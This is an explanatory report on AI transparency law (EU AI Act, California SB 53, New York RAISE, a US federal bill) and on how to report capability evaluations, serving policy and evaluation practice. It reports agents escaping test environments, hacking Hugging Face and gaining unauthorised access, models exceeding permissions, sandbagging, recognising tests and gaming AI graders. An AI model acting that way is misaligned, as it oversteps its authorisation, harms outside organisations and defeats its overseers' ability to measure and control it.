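In some cases the Act treats a company that modifies a model as the provider of the modified model, which gives the company duties of its own. Under the code, its documentation then covers only the modification, and the form has a field for naming the original model. A software company that retrained a model on thousands of maths lessons, for example, would have to check whether the Act treats it as a provider.

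### The public summary of training content

The summary of training data is the only public document that the four Article 53 duties produce. Developers must follow a template from the AI Office. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the summary should make training data more transparent and help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, to exercise their rights. According to the trade publication PYMNTS, developers must also list the top 10% of the internet domains from which they collected data. A software company could check that list for its country's main educational sites, but smaller sites would not appear.

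Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticises the template for accepting broad ranges where precise figures would reveal more about the size and make-up of the data. This criticism is unsurprising, since Open Future had proposed a stricter version. Open Future also found that three companies had signed the code and then released new models without the required summary, which is harder to dismiss.

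Other checks found similar gaps. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported no training-data summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. Maynard's *EU AI Act Training Transparency* later found none from Anthropic, Mistral or xAI, which instead offered a paragraph of prose in a model card. Maynard attributes much of this to timing, because developers have until August 2, 2027 to produce summaries for models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 after that cut-off, so the later deadline does not excuse its missing summary.

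The AI Office can check that a developer has filled in the template for the training-data summary correctly, but it will not examine whether the developer used a particular book or article, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*. An author who suspects that a summary leaves something out has to prove it in a national court.

### Enforcement since August 2026

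The AI Office gained its powers over developers of general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. According to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Mätzler reports that the Commission sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, described the requests two days later in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. It also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright,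 including developers that had not published a training summary. A company that ignores a first request can expect a second, and risks a fine if it ignores that too.

In October, Virkkunen discussed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a report by Euronews, links the requests to two incidents over the summer, in which an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the model library Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. The topics Virkkunen listed match those of August, so these may be the same requests. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. Still, the episode shows the difference a statute makes, since the AI Office can demand better answers, while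 the OECD, for example, has no comparable power when a company's report under the Hiroshima code is thin.

Press accounts of the requests mention safety, security and copyright, but not what developers give to downstream providers. For that part of the Act, the AI Office has opened a channel through which downstream providers can report a developer, and the European Commission promises to treat their reports confidentially. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), if a complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must hear the complainant before it closes the case without a decision against the developer. The developer gets at least 21 days to answer any preliminary findings. A small company may still hesitate to report a supplier on which its whole product depends.

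Shortly before enforcement began, the EU amended the AI Act through the "digital omnibus", which took effect on July 27, 2026. The European Commission's updated text marks no change to Article 53, so developers' documentation duties remain the same. But the omnibus postponed the rules for many high-risk AI systems, including some used in education, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Parliament and Council blamed late technical standards and slow preparations in the member states. Companies building such systems therefore have, for now, fewer legal duties of their own to cite when they request information under Measure 1.2.

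The omnibus also gave the AI Office exclusive oversight of AI systems built on a model from the same company or corporate group, according to the CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. If OpenAI sold a homework tutor built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise both. A national authority would normally supervise an independent company's tutor, and would have to go through the AI Office to see the model's documentation.

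## What must developers publish under the California and New York laws?

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers must publish most of what these laws require them to document, whereas the EU's form goes to regulators and customers. But the state laws cover far fewer models than the AI Act, and their more demanding requirements deal only with catastrophes.

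### Who has to report in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The invented model used above to illustrate the EU form, at 2.3 × 10^24 operations, would need more than 40 times as much computing to qualify. A *large* frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. An earlier draft set that figure at $100 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

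The company behind the homework tutor would almost certainly not be a frontier developer, even if it fine-tuned a frontier model on thousands of maths lessons. The definition depends on how much computing the developer itself uses or intends to use, and the company's share would be tiny.

### The transparency report

Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must give:

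- the developer's website
- a way for people to contact the developer
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports
- the types of output it produces, such as text or images
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use.

A developer could cover all this in a few lines. For a hypothetical model, it might give a web address and a contact form, then write, "Released March 3. English, French and Spanish. Text and images. For writing, coding and data analysis. Not for users under 13 or for weapons development."

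Large frontier developers must add summaries of:

- their assessments of catastrophic risks from the model
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved
- other steps they took to follow their frontier AI framework for this model.

The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. SB 53 does not require developers to look for or report a harm such as a model teaching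 a million pupils the wrong way to add fractions.

The report is due only when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party. Letting outsiders use a model mainly to help develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. A developer can therefore use a powerful model internally for months before it must publish a report.

### How far outsiders were involved

The item on third-party evaluators requires a large developer to describe any involvement they had, but does not require the developer to use them. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) reads the item the same way.

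The rules for frontier AI frameworks are similar. A framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including risk thresholds, security for unreleased model weights and the use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards. A developer that does not use third parties may say so.

However, SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. If a developer promises in its framework that an outside body will test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, it would break the law by skipping the test. The developer could remove the promise, but it would have to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Legislators dropped a clause of SB 53 that would have required independent audits from 2030.

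### Redactions and false statements

Developers may redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. They must also keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could subpoena it.

Frontier developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. Both bans exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Legislators added this exemption to answer opponents of the bill.

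These bans don't cover ordinary claims about quality. If a developer exaggerated how well its model checks proofs, the tutoring company would have to rely on its contract or on general consumer and business law.

### Confidential reports to the state

Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of internal risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they give the office in writing. Only staff with a specific need to know may see the summaries. An earlier draft would have made developers publish these assessments.

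All frontier developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The statute recognises four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft or alteration, that leads to death or injury
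- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Only the deception category can apply before anyone has been harmed. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, legislators narrowed some of the other categories to cover only actual harm.

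### Penalties

A large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework, or if it makes a banned statement. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The draft set the maximum at $10 million. The AI Office's fines for developers of general-purpose models can be far higher, because their maximum rises with worldwide turnover.

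SB 53 requires smaller frontier developers to publish the seven basic items too, but its penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers.

No auditor checks the reports, so the state relies heavily on insiders to learn when one is false. The law protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they have reasonable cause to report a violation to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. Legislators removed contractors from these protections before passing the bill.

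### New York's version

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The amendments followed in March 2026. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports in New York, as in California. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as all built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

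The differences between New York and California lie mainly in supervision and enforcement:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Time to report a safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| State body that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

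A developer that already publishes a full report for California should have little to add for New York. New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents will matter more, since 72 hours leaves much less time to investigate first.

New York's choice of a financial regulator may also help other states. Narayan (2026) proposes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states exchange confidential safety reports over a secure platform that financial regulators already use. Deployers would learn nothing directly from the exchange because the reports would remain confidential.

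### SB 53's first year

There is no official count of the reports developers have produced under SB 53. Developers publish transparency reports on their own websites, and the statute does not create a central register. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, but it need not include the number of risk summaries it received. The Department of Technology's first recommendations on the law's definitions are also due by January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

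The known disputes concern OpenAI. In February, Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog group's claim that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, and so may have violated SB 53, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

A more detailed accusation came in September from the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies. Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet the law's requirements. In it, the company promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and assign it a tier from one to three for each. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. The Midas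 Project counts at least three violations.

OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older Preparedness Framework and rated Astra's cyber risk "critical", the highest level. It described the newer framework as explaining how its existing practices fit particular legal requirements.

That is a reasonable defence on cyber risk, because SB 53 does not prescribe a format for the summaries and OpenAI did publish a result. It is much weaker on loss of control. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework does not include an assessment of that risk, so its results could not replace the missing one. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, but SB 53 would still require it to publish a summary of the results. Three violations at the maximum penalty would cost it $3 million.

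The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents exposed a different gap, because California concluded that it did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway. The broadcaster KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, and that other developers' silence did not prove they had had none. In August, OpenAI, which had originally opposed SB 53, asked California to extend the law to models still in training, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

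California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the attack and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company in San Francisco on November 16 (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026). His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public its experiments were under strict control while it missed or ignored signs that its agents had already escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

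The title page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. This may be because SB 53 provides only for penalties, while Bonta is also asking the court to order OpenAI to change its conduct. The unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices in general, so a breach of SB 53 could still support the state's case. But the state has not announced a penalty under SB 53, and no court has decided how much detail a transparency report needs.

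Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that the law delivers "disclosure of intentions" where verified compliance is necessary. This slightly understates what the law does, since large developers must also report results and can be fined for breaking their commitments, but the criticism about verification is right. The Midas Project could identify the missing tiers from public documents, but it could not have determined whether a published tier was accurate.

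*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on implementing SB 53, is more hopeful. It presents the law as a way to collect evidence for later policy, with companies designing their own safety practices and the state checking their claims. It concedes that California still needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure it hears about serious incidents. People who worked on the report have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services, so they know the subject well but are no longer all independent of it.

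### A federal bill for ordinary users

In March 2026, Representative Don Beyer introduced the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (H.R. 8094) in the U.S. House of Representatives. It is only a proposal, but it would give users and deployers much more of what they need. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, would have a year to write detailed rules, which would apply 90 days later.

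| Information | SB 53 | H.R. 8094 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended uses and languages | Yes | Yes |
| Types of output and restrictions on use | Yes | Not listed |
| Foreseen limitations | No | Yes |
| Test results | Catastrophic risks only, from large developers | Performance on public or industry-standard benchmarks |
| Versions | Release date | Version, release date and past edits |
| Training data | No, though another California law covers it | Sources, collection, size, composition and cutoff date |
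| Contact point | Yes | Not listed |

Under the bill, developers would also describe the precautions their models take when a wrong or harmful answer is more likely. The listed subjects include health, education, hiring and information relating to children, as well as weapons and cybersecurity. The tutoring company could look up how a model handles risky questions about education. Test results could come from the developer or from an audit, which the bill does not require.

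Developers would publish the information on their own sites in a form consumers can understand. The FTC would host similar information in one place in a machine-readable format, so a company could compare several models without searching through long system cards. Developers could redact material for security, public safety or federal law reasons. Unlike SB 53, the bill has no exception for trade secrets, and developers would probably resist that omission.

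The bill would also cover more models than the California law. Besides models trained with more than 10^26 operations, it would cover models with more than 10 million monthly users or downloads, and models that perform well at tasks posing significant risks, including to consumer protection or civil rights. It exempts "fully open-source" models but does not define the term.

The tutoring company might have duties of its own. The bill applies to anyone who "provides use of or services from" a qualifying model, and it sets rules for models built on other models, including those reached through a developer's programming interface. A company that builds on another developer's model would link to that developer's disclosures and document any significant changes it had made. The school could then trace the product to its underlying model, which neither the EU form nor SB 53 guarantees. The bill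 is less clear about whether a company that only adds instructions and a login page has built a new model, so the FTC would have to settle this in its rules.

### What helps when the worry is not catastrophe

For now, a deployer in the United States has to rely on the state laws, and the seven basic items in California's report are the most useful part for a company selling a homework tutor. The company would check the restrictions on use first, because a rule against younger users could end the project. The list of languages can rule out a model, but the model may not explain fractions well in every language listed. The list of intended uses is similarly limited, since a developer can include "education" without having tested the model on any lessons.

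The release date helps the company notice that a model has changed. A substantially modified version needs a new report, but each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides which changes are substantial. A small update that made the tutor worse at marking proofs might not require a new report.

The summaries from large developers are less relevant. A school may reasonably want to know that a model has passed tests for dangerous capabilities, but those tests do not measure how often the model misleads pupils. If the company chooses a model below the computing threshold, SB 53 does not require the developer to publish a transparency report for it.

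The contact point may be the most valuable item, since the company can use it to ask about anything the report leaves out. But SB 53 does not require the developer to answer, whereas the EU code gives its signatories a deadline for answering.

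## What makes a capability disclosure informative?

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to summarise the results of their catastrophic risk assessments, but it doesn't set out how to report a test. A developer could write that its model "could not" break into a company's network, and readers would not know whether the model had failed once or a thousand times, or whether it had the tools it needed to succeed. Readers need to know how the developer arrived at such a result to judge what it rules out.

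### From a set of tasks to a claim

Suppose a developer wants to test whether its model can break into a company's computer network without human help. The test would have six steps, and the developer's report needs to include some facts from each.

1. They choose a set of tasks, here a number of simulated networks with a file to steal from each. The report should give the number of tasks, explain how closely they resemble real networks, and mention whether copies are on the internet, where the model could have met them in training.
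2. They set up the model. They write its instructions, give it tools such as a command line, limit its time and spending, and perhaps switch off the safeguards that make it refuse. This work is called elicitation, and its purpose is to bring out the best performance the model is capable of. The report should name the exact version of the model and list these conditions.
3. They run the model many times, because it does not behave identically on every attempt. The report should give the number of attempts at each task and say whether the score is an average or the best run.
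4. They score the runs. The report should define success (does reaching the right machine without finding the file count?) and say whether a program, a person or another AI model did the marking.
5. They compare the score with something, such as the performance of human experts, an earlier model or a threshold they fixed in advance. If they used people, the report should say who they were, how many took part and how much time they had.
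6. They draw a conclusion. The report should explain which result would have led to the opposite conclusion.

The fourth step is getting harder as developers use AI for more of the grading. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's review of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, describes the model as very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly, even where the user wanted something else. This is an impression from using the model, not a measurement, but it is a good reason to ask whether people checked a sample of the AI's grades.

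The same steps apply to harmless capabilities. If a developer advertises that its model marks school proofs with 95% accuracy, a company using the model in a homework tutor needs to know whether the proofs came from a textbook or from real pupils, whose mistakes are messier.

### Twenty failures and three hundred

Suppose the model attempts one of the simulated networks 20 times and fails every time. If its true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of 20 failures is (1 − *p*)^20. That chance is 82% if the true rate is 1%, and still 12% if the true rate is 10%, so 20 failures don't rule out a model that succeeds once in ten attempts.

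Statisticians commonly rule out only those rates that would have made the result less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − *p*)^20 equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that survives:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

A true success rate of up to about 14% is therefore compatible with 20 failures out of 20. After 300 failures the same formula gives about 1%. (Dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answers.)

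| Attempts, all failures | Highest compatible success rate | Chance of at least one success in ten more attempts, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | More than 99% |
| 20 | 14% | 78% |
| 100 | 3% | 26% |
| 300 | 1% | 10% |

The last column matters because a real attacker can try again. "The model could not do it" describes every row equally accurately, yet a model from the second row might well get an attacker into the network within an afternoon, while one from the last row probably would not. A developer can remove the ambiguity by reporting the number of attempts, as in "0 of 20" or "0 of 300".

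The 14% is an upper limit on the true success rate, which may be zero. The 20 failures are some evidence that the rate is low, but the calculation accounts only for chance. If a faulty tool blocked every attempt, 300 failures would be no more informative about the model than one. Similarly, 300 attempts on a single network are weak evidence about other networks. A developer that ran 15 attempts on each of 20 networks should report the results for each network separately, because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

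### One model, two scores

The second step, setting up the model, can change a result even more than the number of attempts. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, uses ARC-AGI-3 to test how well AI agents learn in unfamiliar surroundings. It is a set of simple puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *Results* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the same model scored 70.3% with a different setup.

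The two setups use different harnesses, the software that shows the model each state of the game and passes back its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which covers the previous version of the model, describes both. The standard harness is the same for every developer's models, and a model can carry forward only the notes it writes down. The "provider adapter" uses features that the developer built for its own model. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off.

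According to ARC Prize, the standard harness shows how models compare under identical conditions, and the adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. The choice of harness changes which model ranks first.

| Model | Provider adapter | Standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |

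Faisal reported the standard scores shown here. A company that plans to use OpenAI's own memory features should pay more attention to the first column. One that wants to switch between suppliers, using the same simple software for each, should look at the second. Someone worried about misuse of a model needs the higher figure, since an attacker would also use the better setup.

Scores from the standard harness are not comparable with scores from the adapter. ARC Prize lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6, released in July, and 99.95% for GPT-6, released in September, but the first score came from the standard harness and the second from the adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected to this comparison, which had spread widely. On the standard harness, GPT-6 scored 62.7%, which is still a very large increase over GPT-5.6.

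Even "62.7% on the standard harness" is incomplete, because it omits the reasoning effort. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at six effort levels, and its standard scores ranged from 17.5% at "low" to 62.7% at "max". The model scored higher with effort set to "none" (35.2%) than at "low", but ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run rather than average several, so readers can't tell from these figures whether that difference is due to chance. OpenAI's headline score of 99.9% was the best of the six adapter runs. Choosing the best run made little difference here, as the worst scored 96.7%, but it would overstate the performance of a model whose results varied more.

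Comparisons with people also need care. ARC-AGI-3 scores compare the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline, rather than simply counting solved games. ARC Prize set the baseline after testing about 500 members of the public. For each level, it is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so those who gave up do not affect it. ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the games, while OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public ones. Both can be true, because a game is solvable if some people solve it. For the previous benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between two and ten people tried each task and at least two of them solved it.

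ARC Prize discloses far more than most developers do. It publishes its testing code, recordings of the runs and the cost of each one, and a panel of academics reviews its methods. The published costs also show an unexplained exception to its policy limit of $10,000 per run, since every GPT-6 Astra run it lists cost more than $17,000.

ARC Prize was also careful in its conclusion. It called the result a major milestone but declined to call Astra an artificial general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world. The tutoring company should be just as careful, since a perfect score on puzzle games is not evidence that a model can explain fractions to a ten-year-old.

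### Leaked answers

A score can also mislead if the model saw the test during training. Developers train models on large amounts of internet text, which may include the questions, the answers or discussions of both. A model that has memorised a textbook proof may mark it perfectly but mark a pupil's version of the same argument wrongly.

Models receive ARC tasks as grids of numbers, which people see as coloured squares. In its analysis of the 2025 contest, ARC Prize reported that models had used the benchmark's colour codes in their reasoning although nobody had mentioned the codes to them, presumably because they had learned them in training. This suggests that the format was familiar, even though the benchmark is supposed to measure how models handle unfamiliar problems. It doesn't prove that the models had seen the answers to the hidden tasks.

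To limit the problem, ARC Prize reports frontier models' official scores on tasks it does not publish. It still has to send those tasks to the developers' servers, so it makes developers agree not to retain the data. It calls the set "semi-private" and accepts that some of it may leak over time. It also compares scores on public and hidden tasks. The public ARC-AGI-3 games are harder, so a model should do better on the hidden ones, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones with the official harness. Exposure to the public games in training could explain the gap, but so could chance, and the gap is well within the 15 points that ARC Prize tolerates when it verifies outside submissions.

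A developer reporting its own tests can make the results more informative by stating whether the tasks were public before training ended, whether it searched the training data for them, and how the model did on tasks written after training.

### A setup that holds the model back

In July, OpenAI published another explanation for the 7.8%. Its researchers were puzzled that a model able to solve open problems in mathematics did so badly at simple games. They found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed both settings to match its own products, and the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output.

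OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, and it recommended that others rely on tests that use its preferred settings. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it normally leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. Both positions are reasonable, but OpenAI's experiment establishes that the low score was a poor guide to what customers would get from the model.

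This matters more when the capability is dangerous. OpenAI looked for the fault because the score was embarrassingly low. But a low score on a test of whether a model can help build a weapon is good news for the developer, which then has much less reason to suspect the setup. A list of the elicitation conditions lets outsiders question the setup themselves, for example by asking whether the model could keep its reasoning between steps or whether anyone had tried a second set of instructions.

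### Models that notice the test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes told its testers that it thought they were testing it. A model may behave better when it believes someone is watching, or deliberately do badly to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Mowshowitz lists sandbagging among the concerns for users of GPT-6.2 Astra.

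Running more attempts does not solve this problem, because a model that recognises a simulated network as a simulation may do so every time. Developers can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, report how often they occur, and compare the model's behaviour with and without them. This method misses any suspicions the model does not write down, so a low count is only limited evidence that the model rarely suspected a test.

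### Standards for reporting

McCaslin and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, turned requirements like these into a checklist of 28 criteria. Its six categories cover the threat a test represents, how the testers built and scored it, how they elicited the model's capabilities, the model's results, the baseline for comparison, and the interpretation. The checklist comes with examples of good reporting. Developers can use it when they write a system card, and outsiders can use it to assess one.

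The first version of STREAM covers only benchmarks for chemical and biological risks. Most of its questions would apply equally well to a test of proof marking, but a tutoring company cannot accuse a developer of ignoring STREAM when the standard does not cover such tests. McCaslin and colleagues expect to revise the standard as the science of testing matures.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the developers had published in spring 2025, before the standard existed. Each report included useful details that the others lacked, so the developers could have improved their reports by copying one another. All three were weak on examples of test questions and on detailed lists of elicitation conditions. The second weakness is more serious because two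 settings changed OpenAI's own score so much.

A checklist of this kind assesses only the report, so a developer could meet every criterion by honestly describing a poor test. That would still be an improvement, because readers could see that the test was poor and discount the result.

### A launch announcement, line by line

Many people first see a capability claim in a launch announcement and never open the system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026, opens with two claims that can be checked against the six steps. The first is that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". The second comes from a new test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. The test was inspired by the July attack on Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its permissions 48% of the time, and Astra did so in "0% of cases".

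| Step | ARC-AGI-3 claim | "0% of cases" claim |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Names the benchmark, but not the public or hidden set | Describes the idea of the test, but not the number of tasks |
| Setup | No harness or effort level | Says GPT-5.6 Sol ran without production safeguards; does not say so of Astra |
| Attempts | Not given | Not given |
| Scoring | A percentage, without its meaning | Share of cases in which the model went beyond the authorised target |
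| Comparison | No human baseline | The earlier model |
| Conclusion | The model "saturates" the benchmark | Offered as evidence that Astra is OpenAI's "most aligned model" |

ARC Prize's own account supplies nearly everything missing from the first column. For the second claim, the number of attempts matters a great deal. If OpenAI ran the test only 20 times, Astra might still exceed its permissions in up to 14% of similar cases. The improvement would still be real, because a model that misbehaved 48% of the time would have about a two in a million chance of getting through 20 attempts without doing so, assuming both models faced the same conditions. So the announcement gives fairly good grounds for believing that Astra is better than its predecessor on this test, but much weaker grounds for believing that it never oversteps. A business that gives the model thousands of tasks a week needs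 evidence that it never oversteps.

The model may also have recognised the scenario. Outsiders would need to know how closely the test resembled the attack, which had been in the news for weeks, and whether the attack came up in Astra's reasoning.

The announcement changed after publication. According to The Next Web, Emily Forlini of Fortune compared archived copies and found changes to five figures. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, was 4.2% in the first copy, 2% by that afternoon and later 4.2% again. The score of a rival model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, on a mathematics benchmark fell from 87.8% to 78%. Corrections are welcome, but a customer who read the page while it showed 2% would have seen a hallucination rate less than half the original. OpenAI could have published a dated list of changes with very little effort.

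### Reasons to withhold detail

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything about a test. Some test questions are dangerous in themselves. A report on biological weapons could also show an attacker which steps the model can help with, and the prompts testers used to get past the model's refusals might work for the attacker too.

These are strong arguments for withholding questions, answers and prompts, but they don't apply to most of what a reader needs. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that the model made 300 attempts, that a biologist marked the answers or that the comparison group had ten people. If a real question is unsafe to publish, a developer can describe its form or publish a harmless one of similar difficulty.

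Disclosure can also threaten trade secrets. A developer may have spent months on the software around its model and not want rivals to copy it. But it can usually say what the software does without publishing the code, as OpenAI did when it named the two settings that tripled its score. To avoid revealing its own costs, it can report spending at the prices customers pay, which is how ARC Prize calculates costs. California's rule on redactions already follows this approach.

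The strongest argument for keeping test material secret is that publishing it can ruin the test. Later models may train on the questions, and they may also learn from published scenarios to recognise similar tests. ARC Prize keeps its scoring tasks hidden but publishes its code, its rules and a set of sample tasks, which for ARC-AGI-3 means 25 games that anyone can play. Because the scoring tasks are hidden, outsiders cannot check them for faulty questions and have to trust ARC Prize. It accepts donations from AI labs, but it names its donors and gives them no access to the hidden tasks.

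Developers can also share sensitive details privately. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* notes that several already do so with outside organisations such as national AI safety institutes, but argues that fuller public reporting would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements to the tests. Private sharing works well for dangerous questions and prompts, but it doesn't help the tutoring company, which doesn't receive the details and mostly wants harmless information, such as how many proofs the model marked and how many it got wrong.

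## How does disclosure differ from a mandated audit?

A system card can be wrong even if it reports every attempt, tool and baseline, because the developer is describing its own tests. Outsiders can rerun a public benchmark, but they can't count the failed runs a company left out or see how well it monitors its own models. Anyone checking those things needs access to the company. A developer can invite an evaluator, a government can use its powers to inspect, or a law can require the developer to hire an auditor.

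### Who examines the developer, and with what powers

In the table, the EU AI Office is the example of government inspection, and the new Illinois law is the example of a mandated audit.

| | Self-disclosure | Invited evaluation | Government inspection | Mandated audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the examiner | There is none | The developer | The government | The developer, within legal rules on independence and competence |
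| Access | Whatever the developer publishes | Whatever the two sides agree | Documents and, in some cases, the model | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit |
| Standard | A legal list of contents, or the developer's own format | The evaluator's judgement on an agreed question | The AI Act | The Illinois Act, including the developer's duty to follow its own framework |
| What the public sees | The developer's document, often redacted | Depends on the agreement | No general duty to publish the results | A summary and a redacted report |
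| After a bad finding | A penalty, if someone can show a violation | Bad publicity | Corrective orders, fines, or withdrawal from the EU market | Recommendations, and possibly a lawsuit by the state |

Suppose a developer promises in its frontier AI framework to run a network break-in test 300 times before each release, then runs it only 20 times. If its transparency report omits the number, the public will probably never know unless an employee speaks up. An invited evaluator might notice if the agreement covers the test logs. The AI Office could demand the logs, but it would first need a reason to do so. An auditor in Illinois should routinely find the discrepancy, because comparing a company's promises with its records is a large part of the job.

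### The Illinois audit

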